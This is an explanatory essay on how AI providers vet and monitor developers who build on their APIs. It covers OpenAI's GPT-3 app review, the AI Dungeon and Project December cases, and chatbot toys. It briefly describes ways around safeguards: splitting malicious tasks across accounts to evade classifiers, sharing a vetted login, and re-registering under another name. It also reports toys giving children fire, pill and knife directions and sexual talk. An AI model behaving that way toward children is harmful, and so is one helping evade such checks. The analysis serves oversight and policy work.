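# Vetting developers who build on frontier AI models

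## What a model provider can check about a developer

Frontier AI models are the most capable models available at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them and sell access to them. Some customers chat with a model directly. Others are developers, the businesses and programmers who use it to build products such as a tutoring app, a customer-service line or a talking toy. Their software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. Vetting means checking these developers before and after giving them access. A provider may require only a working credit card, or it may also check passports, ownership records and proof of professional standing.

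BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, illustrates the purpose of vetting with a security firm that looks for weaknesses in a bank's software in order to fix them. An AI company might reasonably help that firm but refuse the same help to an unknown entity in North Korea. The two could send identical requests, and the text of a request is poor evidence of who sent it or what they will do with the answer.

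### From provider to developer to end user

The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The developer is the person or company that builds a product on the provider's API. The end user uses that product and usually has no account with the provider.

Suppose a pupil types a question into a homework app. The app passes it to the developer's server, which adds the developer's instructions to the model and an API key, a secret string that identifies the developer's account, and sends it all to the provider. The provider checks the key, runs the model and returns an answer, which the server passes on to the pupil. The text and key the provider receives don't necessarily reveal who the pupil is, their age, or even that the app is for children.

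The provider knows more about the developer, but not much. According to OpenAI's *Production best practices*, an ordinary OpenAI account consists of an organisation name and number, members, billing details, projects, keys, and a usage limit that rises automatically as usage grows. The provider can also learn from the developer's traffic. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) lists what a seller of ready-made models could log for each request: the time, the size, the sender's internet address, the account credentials, the input and the output. Providers already log some of this because they charge by use. But the internet address often belongs to the developer's server, so the provider can learn little from it about the end user.

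OpenAI recommends but does not require that developers send a "safety identifier", a scrambled code that stands for one end user without naming that person. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, software sorts GPT-5 requests by risk, and an account that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation. If the developer sends identifiers, OpenAI can block the one end user instead, although the developer must then stop that person from opening a new account. Anthropic also lets developers choose whether to pass on user codes, according to its *API Safeguards Tools*. Developers are also responsible for finding out who their end users are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises them to make people log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further.

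Some developers reach a model through another company, which can limit what the model's provider sees. Amazon sells other firms' models through its cloud service Bedrock, and AWS's *Data protection* states that the model makers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the model's replies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may run its own automated checks for breaches of the model makers' rules, with privacy terms that depend on the model. Developers can also use gateways, which let them reach many providers through one account. Vercel's gateway forwards codes identifying end users to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta if the developer supplies them, as *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) explains. OpenRouter groups all of a developer's end users under one identity if the developer supplies no codes, and its *User tracking* warns that a single user's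 violation can then affect the whole account. *Position is Power* (2025) uses the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on how far along a supply chain each organisation can see.

### Structured access

A provider can check developers and cut them off only because the model stays on computers that the provider controls. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name and its theory. Under structured access, the provider lets developers use the model but keeps the model file, which they could otherwise copy and alter.

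Shevlane divides controls on an AI system into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as keeping the model from learning a dangerous skill. Others are procedural. For example, a company that does not want its model to diagnose patients can leave the medical knowledge in and turn away customers who plan to use it that way. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Procedural controls become much less effective once a company publishes the model file, because the company cannot monitor what people do with their copies or take the copies back.

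OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into generally safe ones (extracting keywords from a passage), forbidden ones (spam), and ones to judge case by case (writing social media posts). Developers' applications fit this scheme fairly well, because an application narrows what a general model does. For example, OpenAI did not want open-ended chatbots, but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build such a bot by putting a few sample questions and refusals before each user's question. OpenAI received the whole text, so it could in theory notice if the developer later let the bot do more than promised.

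One objection to this vetting is that it gives the provider a great deal of power over other people's businesses, and a company with something to sell may not use that power well. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that giving everyone the model file would not distribute this power, because each user could use the technology but would have no say over how others use it. The point about files seems right, but the reply answers the objection only where an outside body does set the rules, because otherwise a refused developer can appeal only to the company that refused it.

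### Checks before launch and after

A provider can look at who the customer is, what it says it will build, what the product does, and how the account behaves.

A model provider can check a developer's identity and stated purpose at sign-up. These checks are called know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines KYC as verifying clients' identity and intent before giving them a sensitive service, and traces it to efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing. For a company, KYC includes finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, who may not be the person signing the forms. Stated purpose is much weaker evidence than identity, because a provider can compare a passport with a face and a database but has little to compare a stated purpose with until a product exists.

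In app review, the provider checks the developer's product against the provider's rules. This can happen before launch if the developer submits a working version, as OpenAI required in its early review of GPT-3 applications. But the product usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change it at any time after approval. A provider can also test products after launch by buying and using them as an ordinary customer would.

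A provider can check a developer's account behaviour only once access has begun. Software and human reviewers then monitor the traffic for signs of misuse. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI companies' industry body, gives the example of a user who sends many queries in an hour about increasingly specific ways to break into software, none of which triggers a filter alone. Javadi and colleagues suggest that a high rate of face-recognition requests may point to mass surveillance, but stress that such usage patterns will often indicate misuse without proving it. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that classifiers, the programs that sort requests into harmful and harmless, are prone to miss a malicious task that a user has split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts.

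Providers can combine these checks through tiered access, which gives customers more capable models or looser safeguards as they pass stricter checks. For example, a verified medical researcher working on vaccines might get a version that discusses pathogens more freely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes requiring identity checks, logging and revocable access for any use of the strongest systems, so that an identifiable party is accountable for each use. Providers' existing vetted access programmes are narrower and mainly cover cybersecurity and biology.

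### Four sources of harm

Which check is worth making depends on where the harm comes from.

A malicious developer signs up to do damage and will lie about its purpose, so a questionnaire catches only those that lie badly. An identity check may deter it or push it into using someone else's name. Its traffic may later show that it is malicious.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks don't catch a careless developer that gives its real name, describes its product truthfully, and ships something harmful because nobody tested it properly. Finding the problem requires testing the product. OpenAI advises developers to "red-team" their own applications, that is, attack them as a hostile user would, but careless developers are presumably the least likely to do so.

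Some developers are fronts, companies with valid paperwork that act for a party the provider refuses to serve, such as a sanctioned body, a firm in an excluded country or a customer it has already banned. A front's product may be harmless, or it may have no product. To detect one, a provider can check its beneficial ownership and where its money and traffic come from. Location alone can be enough for a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds.

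Finally, an honest developer may have bad users or have its API keys stolen. It rightly passes every check at sign-up, so the useful measures all come later: keys that expire, monitoring that detects sudden changes in traffic, and end-user identifiers that let the provider block one person without cutting off the developer.

These cases can look the same to a provider. A burst of requests about malware from a small tutoring company could come from any of them, and the right response might be a ban, a warning, an inquiry into the owners or a new API key. Stricter vetting before granting access does not solve the problem either. The Forum's 2026 report notes that people fabricate credentials and change employers, that legitimate organisations contain insiders with bad intentions, and that small organisations may lack the staff to meet demanding requirements.

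### How rare misuse makes refusals wrong

When malicious developers are rare, even a fairly good screen can refuse far more honest developers than malicious ones. Suppose 100,000 developers sign up and 100 of them are malicious. If the screen catches 80% of the malicious developers and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, it stops 80 malicious developers and refuses 1,998 honest ones, so only about 4% of its refusals are correct.

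If the same 100 bad applicants were among 2,000 developers who want one dangerous capability, an equally accurate screen would stop 80 of them and refuse 38 honest applicants, so about 68% of its refusals would be correct. The only change is the base rate, the share of applicants who are bad before any check, which is 0.1% in the open pool and 5% in the narrow one.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. It uses the example of a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in record and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it caught 70% of the break-in records, the share of correct alarms would fall only from 66% to 58%. The false-alarm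 rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does, and the same is true for the open pool of developers. Catching all 100 malicious developers would raise the share of correct refusals from about 4% to about 5%, while cutting the rate of wrongful refusals from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 44%.

A provider need not refuse a developer as soon as it flags them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes policies built around a waiting time. OpenAI's warning email similarly gives developers about a week's grace.

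Real false-refusal rates are hard to find. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, compared with the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals and under 0.4% of all bans. These figures cover all of Anthropic's products, including chatbot accounts. The overturned bans are best read as a minimum for wrongful bans, because most banned users did not appeal and some who did may have lost unfairly. The figures also can't be used to calculate a false-refusal rate without the number of honest accounts.

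### Weighing the benefit against the cost

A low share of correct refusals does not by itself make a screen a bad idea. If one malicious customer could do enormous damage, turning away 25 honest ones to stop it might be a fair price. The net benefit per applicant is

p·s·(1−r)·H − (1−p)·f·C − k

where

- p is the base rate,
- s is the share of bad applicants that the screen catches,
- r is the share of the harm that would happen anyway, through another model,
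- H is the harm that a bad applicant would do on average if let in,
- f is the false-refusal rate, the share of honest applicants that the screen turns away,
- C is the cost of one such refusal, and
- k is the cost of checking one applicant.

The first term is the harm the screen prevents, the second is the loss to honest applicants, and the third is the burden on everyone who applies.

Suppose that in the invented example a wrongful refusal costs $1,000, a check costs $5, and no other model is available, so r is zero. In the open pool, the screen is worth its cost if the average malicious developer would do more than about $31,000 of harm. In the narrow pool, the threshold is $600. If half the harm would happen anyway, both thresholds double. The difference between the pools supports checking everyone lightly and saving expensive checks for people who ask for something dangerous.

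Of the seven quantities, k is the easiest to know, since the provider pays it. The base rate and the catch rate are much harder, because a provider can't count the bad customers it missed. H may be the hardest of all, because most misuse is probably petty and the average can depend on a rare disaster that nobody has yet observed. r depends on what competitors offer and on which models people can download, so any new release can change it. C falls mostly on the refused developer, who may lose a product or a business, while the provider loses one customer's fees. Much of H falls on outsiders too. A provider that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate both C and H, and it is not obvious whether these errors will make its screening too strict or too lax.

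The formula also doesn't account for people who fail and try again under another name, as operators of account networks do. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts will succeed about half the time, so the effective s is about 50% rather than 80%. On the other hand, the formula understates the screen's benefit by leaving out deterrence, since some bad actors will never apply to a provider that asks for a passport.

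## OpenAI's review of every GPT-3 application, 2020 to 2023

For about two years, developers could not release a product built on GPT-3 until OpenAI had approved it. The company opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta for chosen users, and wrote that summer that it had "individually vetted" them (OpenAI, 2020). By September 18, it also required a "production review" of each application before it went live (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

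### Why open-ended text counted as the main danger

OpenAI defined an open-ended application as one that lets people generate large amounts of text from any prompt with little effort. An open-ended writing tool gives its users most of the model's capabilities, whereas a tool that extracts keywords from a transcript does much the same thing whoever uses it. A reviewer who approves the writing tool is therefore in effect approving the plans of end users whom neither OpenAI nor the developer has met.

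OpenAI also capped the length of the text that applications could generate, to guard against their use in influence operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead the public. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier operations, and that a language model could produce them cheaply. OpenAI considered an application safer if a person checked the outputs, if only certain people could use it, or if it kept to certain topics.

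The guidelines turned this into rules for particular products. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a 2021 programming guide, includes an app that answers questions only from a file of prepared answers. The guide puts that app in OpenAI's "almost always approvable" class, though OpenAI still judged each app in that class individually. OpenAI was stricter about summarisers. It "sometimes" approved those that took at most 150 tokens of input, about a paragraph, and used its content filter, according to guidelines a developer quoted in *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. It approved social chatbots only occasionally, with very strict limits on topic and not as companions, according to a passage quoted in another thread, *Safety guidance*.

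### What developers had to submit

OpenAI required a review once more than five people received the API's output, and Packt's *Going live* warned that colleagues counted towards the five. Developers who launched without approval risked losing their API key without warning and having their account permanently blocked.

OpenAI's staff read the rule broadly. In a forum thread, a developer described a program that used GPT-3 only to identify which musician a comment was about. Users would see a name from the developer's own database and never the model's text. A staff member replied that this still counted as going live.

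Developers filled in a form with their name, the email address of their API account, their LinkedIn profile, company and website, and a description of the use in no more than five lines. OpenAI also asked for the maximum length of inputs and outputs, a description of the customers and safety measures, and a video of up to two minutes per feature. The video had to show how the application handled several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

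The review did little to check applicants' identities. An applicant with no LinkedIn profile or website could write "N/A", and one with no company could write "Personal Usage". The reviewers judged the product, mostly from the developer's own description of it.

By March 2021, OpenAI made approval conditional on measures such as rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can make in a given time), user verification, or having a person check outputs, according to its *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI staff also tested applications for weaknesses by attacking them.

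Developers could not always tell what would pass. In the thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer called jkane asked to see approved requests. A staff member answered that the review was about safety, not originality, and that OpenAI tried to give refused developers feedback so they could change their products. Another developer still found the grey areas confusing. For example, a user could perhaps avoid the limit on summaries by uploading a long text as a "document" and asking the API questions about it.

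The wait for review was only two days, but it came after the developer had built the product. In *Questions About App Review*, a developer whose company served 1,370 car dealerships listed six fairly tame uses, including translation and grammar correction. The developer asked for approval before building them, because a refusal afterward would waste all the programming.

### From compulsory review to none

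By March 2021, more than 300 applications were live and tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, which produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day. On November 18, 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and experiment immediately, though products still needed approval before launch.

The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that OpenAI had dismantled most of its pre-launch review months before Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the end of it on March 1, 2023, in a tweet that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. From October 25, 2022, developers no longer had to wait for an answer and could launch as soon as they submitted a registration form, provided they followed the rules and passed on codes identifying their end users. On November 9, OpenAI dropped registration as well. Both changes came before it released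 ChatGPT at the end of that month, so the rush of developers that followed the release can't explain them.

A spokesperson said OpenAI made the change because it had approved the overwhelming majority of apps and its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year, according to TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*. TechCrunch added that automation would reduce the review staff's workload and let OpenAI take on more developers while it was under pressure to make money.

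The approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary, because OpenAI could have approved 950 of every 1,000 applications whether or not the review was useful. The review would have achieved little if hardly any developers meant harm and the 50 refusals fell on honest people with awkward products. It would have achieved a lot if another 200 developers with harmful plans read the guidelines, saw that they would have to name themselves and record a video, and never applied. Developers with harmful plans could also have lied and been approved. The rate also includes products that developers changed to satisfy a reviewer, and those changes may have been the review's main benefit.

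OpenAI could have learned more by letting a random sample of applications launch without review and comparing how often reviewed and unreviewed applications broke the rules. Its announcements included neither this comparison nor a count of refusals. If OpenAI turned few developers away, the burden on honest ones was mostly the form, the delay and the conditions, and that burden grew with every new applicant.

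The claim about monitoring is more plausible, because traffic is evidence of what an application does and not just of what its developer said it would do. However, neither the spokesperson nor OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, which also credits better automated monitoring, gave detection rates. Traffic also may not reveal some things that developers had to put on the form, such as who the users are. This mattered later, when companies built chatbot toys for children through open sign-up.

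### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex, its code-writing model. It also found a lot of misuse that it had not foreseen or had expected to be rarer, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

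One of OpenAI's standard conditions limited the length of outputs, but a pilot study of long outputs with real customers found that these limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The condition had therefore restricted honest developers for very little benefit. OpenAI came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content could be the greater risk.

App review also misses spammers who generate advertisements in their own accounts and paste them into emails, because they have no app to submit. After November 2021, they didn't have to get through a waitlist either. OpenAI didn't say how many of the hundreds worked this way, how many had launched without permission, or how many had won approval, so the total doesn't show how often its reviewers were wrong.

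### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, a text game made by the Utah startup Latitude, was about as open-ended as an application can be. The player types any action and the model continues the story. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and used the game in its marketing. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

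According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were prompting the game to write sexual stories involving children, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude gives a different account of how this began. It says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned players were publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy. In both accounts, the discovery came from observing players, months after OpenAI had given the game access.

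Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or build its own in a very short time. It built its own, and the haste harmed innocent players. Some complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. Software banned some players by mistake. Until August 2021, staff also read players' private stories to check them, which many players saw as a betrayal. Other players lost their accounts over text the model had written, because both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material.

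A security flaw had made every story in the game accessible, and one player downloaded several hundred thousand of them and analysed 188,000. About 31% contained words suggesting that they were sexually explicit. The game allowed explicit stories about adults, and these were popular, so a crude filter that couldn't tell them from stories about children would flag many players who had broken no rule.

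In August 2021 Latitude and OpenAI agreed on a different arrangement, described in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would continue the story with Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. This spared players many wrongful blocks and kept the flagged material off OpenAI's model, but the most suspect stories continued outside OpenAI's control. Latitude later switched its main AI provider. It now promises in the AI Dungeon guidebook that it never moderates private single-player stories, and relies on limits to what the AI will write.

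### Project December

OpenAI vetted GPT-3's beta users one by one, but one of them shared a login with Jason Rohrer, a game designer in California, who used it to open the model to the public. *The Jessica Simulation*, a 2021 story in the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that Rohrer got the login from a Twitter follower overseas. In the summer of 2020, he launched Project December, a website where anyone could pay $5 to talk to a chatbot or design one.

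One customer was Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old Canadian writer whose fiancée had died eight years earlier. He gave the site a few of her old messages and a paragraph about her, then spent most of a night talking to the resulting chatbot. He had written letters to her in grief therapy but found it hard to believe in them. The chatbot worked better, although he knew it was a program, and he told it that the conversation had "fulfilled something in me". Rohrer saw the appeal but worried that users might get lost in such a world and forget reality.

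OpenAI's guidelines did not allow companions of this kind. When OpenAI learned of the site, it told Rohrer to water it down or close it, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool, according to Gadgets 360 (2021). He refused to add the tool, and on September 1, 2021 he posted a screenshot of the email ending his access. The decision ended GPT-3 chats for all the site's users, including people like Barbeau whom nobody had accused of misuse. Rohrer also alleged that OpenAI was searching all prompts for "Samantha", the name of his own chatbot, and closing any account where it found the name.

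OpenAI had exempted AI Dungeon from its usual filters, and Rohrer had a login he wasn't supposed to have, so neither product seems to have reached users because a reviewer misjudged an application. Both cases show why enforcing rules late hurts users as well as developers. By 2021 people had written stories with these products, spent money on them and, in Barbeau's case, used one to grieve. A refusal before launch would have disappointed mainly the developer, though it would also have meant that Barbeau never had his conversation.

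### Microsoft's application form

Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and kept its own application form for longer than OpenAI did. It introduced the Azure OpenAI Service in November 2021. When the service became generally available in January 2023, developers still had to apply and describe their intended use before getting access. Customers had to register once to experiment and again before going into production, according to Microsoft's *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies*.

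Microsoft limited Azure OpenAI Service to approved enterprise customers and partners, according to its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Customers chose their uses from a list and could not use the models for anything else. A copy of the form posted by a Japanese blogger, hepokon365 (2024), in *Azure OpenAI Serviceの利用申請* allowed customers to use the models to help write journalism, but only on pre-defined topics, only for internal users, and never for political campaigns. Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* warned that applicants to Azure's separate government cloud could be refused if they applied from a personal email address.

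Microsoft checked who its customers were and what they promised, whereas OpenAI had asked to see the product working. Microsoft's approach suits a company that sells largely to established businesses, but it shut out hobbyists regardless of their intentions. After OpenAI dropped its review, Microsoft's form probably prevented little harm to the public, because most people Microsoft refused could get much the same models from OpenAI without approval.

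Microsoft has since dropped the form for most models. Customers still need approval to use certain restricted models, or to turn off the content filters or abuse monitoring. Only those who work with a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can ask to turn these off.

### Apps listed inside ChatGPT

OpenAI still reviews one group of products before launch, the apps it lists inside ChatGPT. It began taking submissions on December 17, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). These apps, which developers now submit as "plugins", let ChatGPT use an outside service, for example to order groceries or search for an apartment.

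OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to verify their identity, as an individual or a business, and upload the plugin for an automated scan. If the plugin connects to the developer's server, the developer must also prove control of the web domain and give reviewers a test login, a video, and eight test cases: five in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. OpenAI emails refused developers the reason, and they can appeal by replying.

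After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day. If a changed tool fails the automated checks, ChatGPT keeps using the description OpenAI previously approved, and new tools stay unavailable until they pass. This partly solves the problem of products that change after approval. But the updates being held back are to tool descriptions, so a developer could presumably still change what a tool does without changing its description.

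Listed apps also run inside OpenAI's own product, whereas developers run API products under their own brands. OpenAI decides which apps appear in its directory, and its own reputation is at stake. It requires listed apps to be suitable for all audiences, but does not require this of every product built on the API.

Under the usage policies that took effect on November 20, 2026, ordinary API products need no prior approval. OpenAI still requires approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, and for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. Some of the old conditions are now recommendations, including limiting the length of outputs and, where possible, choosing replies from a fixed set. A company that builds a homework helper on the API can release it without OpenAI reviewing it first. To list a version in ChatGPT that connects to the company's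 own server, the company would have to verify its identity and submit a test login, a video and eight test cases.

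## Chatbot toys built through open sign-up, 2025 and 2026

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker. Most toys of this kind send what the child says over the internet to a model that an AI company runs, then speak the reply. In the autumn of 2025, Kumma's replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Futurism. FoloToy could build on that model without showing OpenAI the bear, because OpenAI had dropped its pre-launch review three years earlier.

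### The teddy bear and the suspension

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma, a toy bear, and three other AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group that surveys the toy market every year. Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire, told the testers where to find pills, and discussed sexual fetishes at length, including role-play between teacher and student. The testers were adults who raised these subjects on purpose. A small child could easily ask about matches, though probably not about fetishes.

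FoloToy looks careless rather than malicious. It sold the bear, Kumma, openly under its own name and had nothing to gain from a toy that talked about sex. It first withdrew Kumma, then stopped selling all its products while it did a safety audit. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy that November for violating its policies. The suspension presumably affected any FoloToy product that relied on OpenAI's models, including toys that families already owned.

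FoloToy's halt was temporary. PIRG said in December that the company had changed Kumma after the audit, according to The National (2025). FoloToy later claimed to offer GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. FoloToy's claim would also have been wrong in that last case, because GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model.

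The Kumma bear has improved, whatever model it now uses. When PIRG tested seven AI toys in November 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

### What providers asked a would-be toymaker

PIRG also tested how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. For a report published in March 2026, its researchers applied to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that they applied as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Four of the companies asked for little more than an email address, a credit card and agreement to their terms. Only Anthropic asked how the applicants intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

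The researchers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking under 15 minutes on each. The three were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News story. If that is right, Anthropic's question didn't stop PIRG from building the bear. Anthropic allows children's products, but it requires organisations to agree to extra guidelines before offering a product to under-18s. NBC's reporters found that developers who signed up as individuals were never shown these guidelines, so an inventor working alone could miss them without lying.

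The test covered only the first few minutes after an account was opened. A provider might still notice a toy once thousands of children were talking to it, but by then the toys would already be in people's homes, and a provider that relies on noticing them later has to be good at it.

### Age limits for chatbots and rules for developers

All five companies set a minimum age for their own chatbots. Meta's is 13, and the other four companies' rules compare as follows.

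| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Rule for developers' products |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Children's products allowed if the developer keeps minors safe |
| Google | 13 | No products aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
| xAI | 13 | Business terms omit the ban on under-13s |
| Anthropic | 18 | Children's products allowed with age-appropriate safeguards and a notice that the product uses AI |

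R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, argues that it makes no sense for companies without a child-safe chatbot of their own to let anyone with a credit card build one from the same technology. A reasonable defence of the looser rule is that developers can restrict topics, filter replies and write instructions for a particular age group, so a reading tutor can be much safer for a seven-year-old than the general chatbot. Banning all such products would lose the good ones. But this defence assumes that the developer has taken these precautions, and four of the five companies did not ask PIRG whether it had taken them or needed to.

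Google's rule avoids the problem on paper. In practice PIRG found five toys on sale whose makers claimed to use Google's models.

### Tracing a toy to an account

Those claims are poor evidence. PIRG also counted more than 20 toys whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models, but some misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' models. Sellers also have a reason to advertise a famous chatbot even if the toy doesn't use it.

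The provider also may not know whether a toy uses its model. Alilo sells a plastic bunny for children as young as 3, and PIRG reported in December 2025 that the toy discussed sexual topics. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from its domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The bunny could still use an OpenAI model, because Alilo could have hired a contractor that used the contractor's own account, or bought access through a cloud service or gateway. Any requests OpenAI saw would then appear to come from another company.

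OpenAI could investigate by buying a toy bunny, reading it an odd sentence and searching recent traffic for the same words. A match would identify the account, but finding no match would prove much less. The toy might have misheard the sentence, OpenAI might not keep that customer's logs, or the traffic might run through a cloud service whose logs OpenAI can't see.

A provider can suspend a developer's account only if it can find it. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but its bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in PIRG's 2026 tests. FoloToy, which had lost its access to OpenAI's models, fixed its bear. Two toys are too few to show that the suspension explains the different outcomes, and FoloToy had also received far more bad publicity.

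### Why monitoring missed the toys

OpenAI responded to PIRG's report by saying that its policies apply to every developer on its API, that it punishes violations, and that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. Anthropic cited the safeguards it requires of developers. Google and xAI did not reply to NBC.

In the known cases, outsiders found the faults. PIRG found them in Kumma and Alilo's bunny in 2025 and in a stuffed panda from GoLabs in 2026. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested three more toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". This record is somewhat unfair to the providers, since a toymaker that OpenAI quietly warned or cut off would probably never make the news, so we can't use it to estimate what share of bad toys monitoring catches. But Kumma's conversations had been passing through OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI announced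 the suspension only after PIRG had published them.

One likely reason is that much of what the toys said is harmful only because a child is listening. The GoLabs panda gave a researcher a ten-point list of places to find knives around the house and explained how to strike a match. An adult might want the same information, and a classifier that blocked such answers for everyone would annoy many adults, so the provider needs to know that the account is used for a toy. It could often infer this from the developer's instructions, which presumably tell the model to talk like a toy character, such as a friendly panda.

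Other faults never show up in the provider's traffic, so even perfect monitoring of a model's replies would miss them. PIRG found that a robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher even in a mode that was supposed to prevent it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* that the toymaker Bondu left about 50,000 records of conversations with its toys openly accessible in January 2026.

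### A question, a register or a test

If a provider asked at sign-up whether a product is for children, a toymaker would need about a minute to answer. FoloToy would probably have answered truthfully, since it was advertising the bear to the public. The answer helps only if the provider acts on it, for example by applying stricter filters to the account.

Developers will also answer less honestly if the truth would hurt them. Google's ban gives toymakers a reason to lie, while OpenAI and Anthropic could ask without threatening anyone's business. Sellers on Amazon already give convenient answers about age. A coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts found many Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as 3 but gave an age range of 16 to 18 in the product settings.

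Cross would like providers to go further and keep a register of every developer who has said they want to make a product for children. A provider could then send these developers its guidelines, monitor their traffic on the assumption that the users are children, and buy some of their toys to test. If the register were public, a shop could check whether FoloToy had access to GPT-5.1. A small toymaker would have to fill in a form and reveal its supplier to competitors, which seems a modest burden. The register would still miss toymakers that buy access through a contractor or gateway, unless those intermediaries had to pass on their customers' names.

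A test before sale would probably have caught the problems with Kumma, the bunny and the panda, because it would have shown how the toys behave, which a question or a register cannot do. Cross said that toymakers could have "easily spotted" many of the problems if they had looked harder, according to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*. The test would have to be long, though, because the panda's and the bunny's filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The toymaker would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

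If a thorough test cost $5,000, a company that sold 500,000 of a toy would pay one cent per toy, while one that sold 500 would pay $10, a tenth of Kumma's price. The smaller company would have to pay that again each time the model changed. Some small toymakers, including careful ones, would give up.

The provider could pay instead. At the same invented price, testing 20 toys would cost OpenAI $100,000, which it can easily afford. Testing these toys would also be a better use of the money than screening every developer, because bad products appear to be common among chatbot toys. Two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests gave both sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. Seven toys are too few to establish a base rate, but the true rate is unlikely to be anywhere near as low as one in a thousand. The case is weaker for children's products in general, since there must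 be far more homework and story apps than chatbot toys.

### Shops and lawmakers step in

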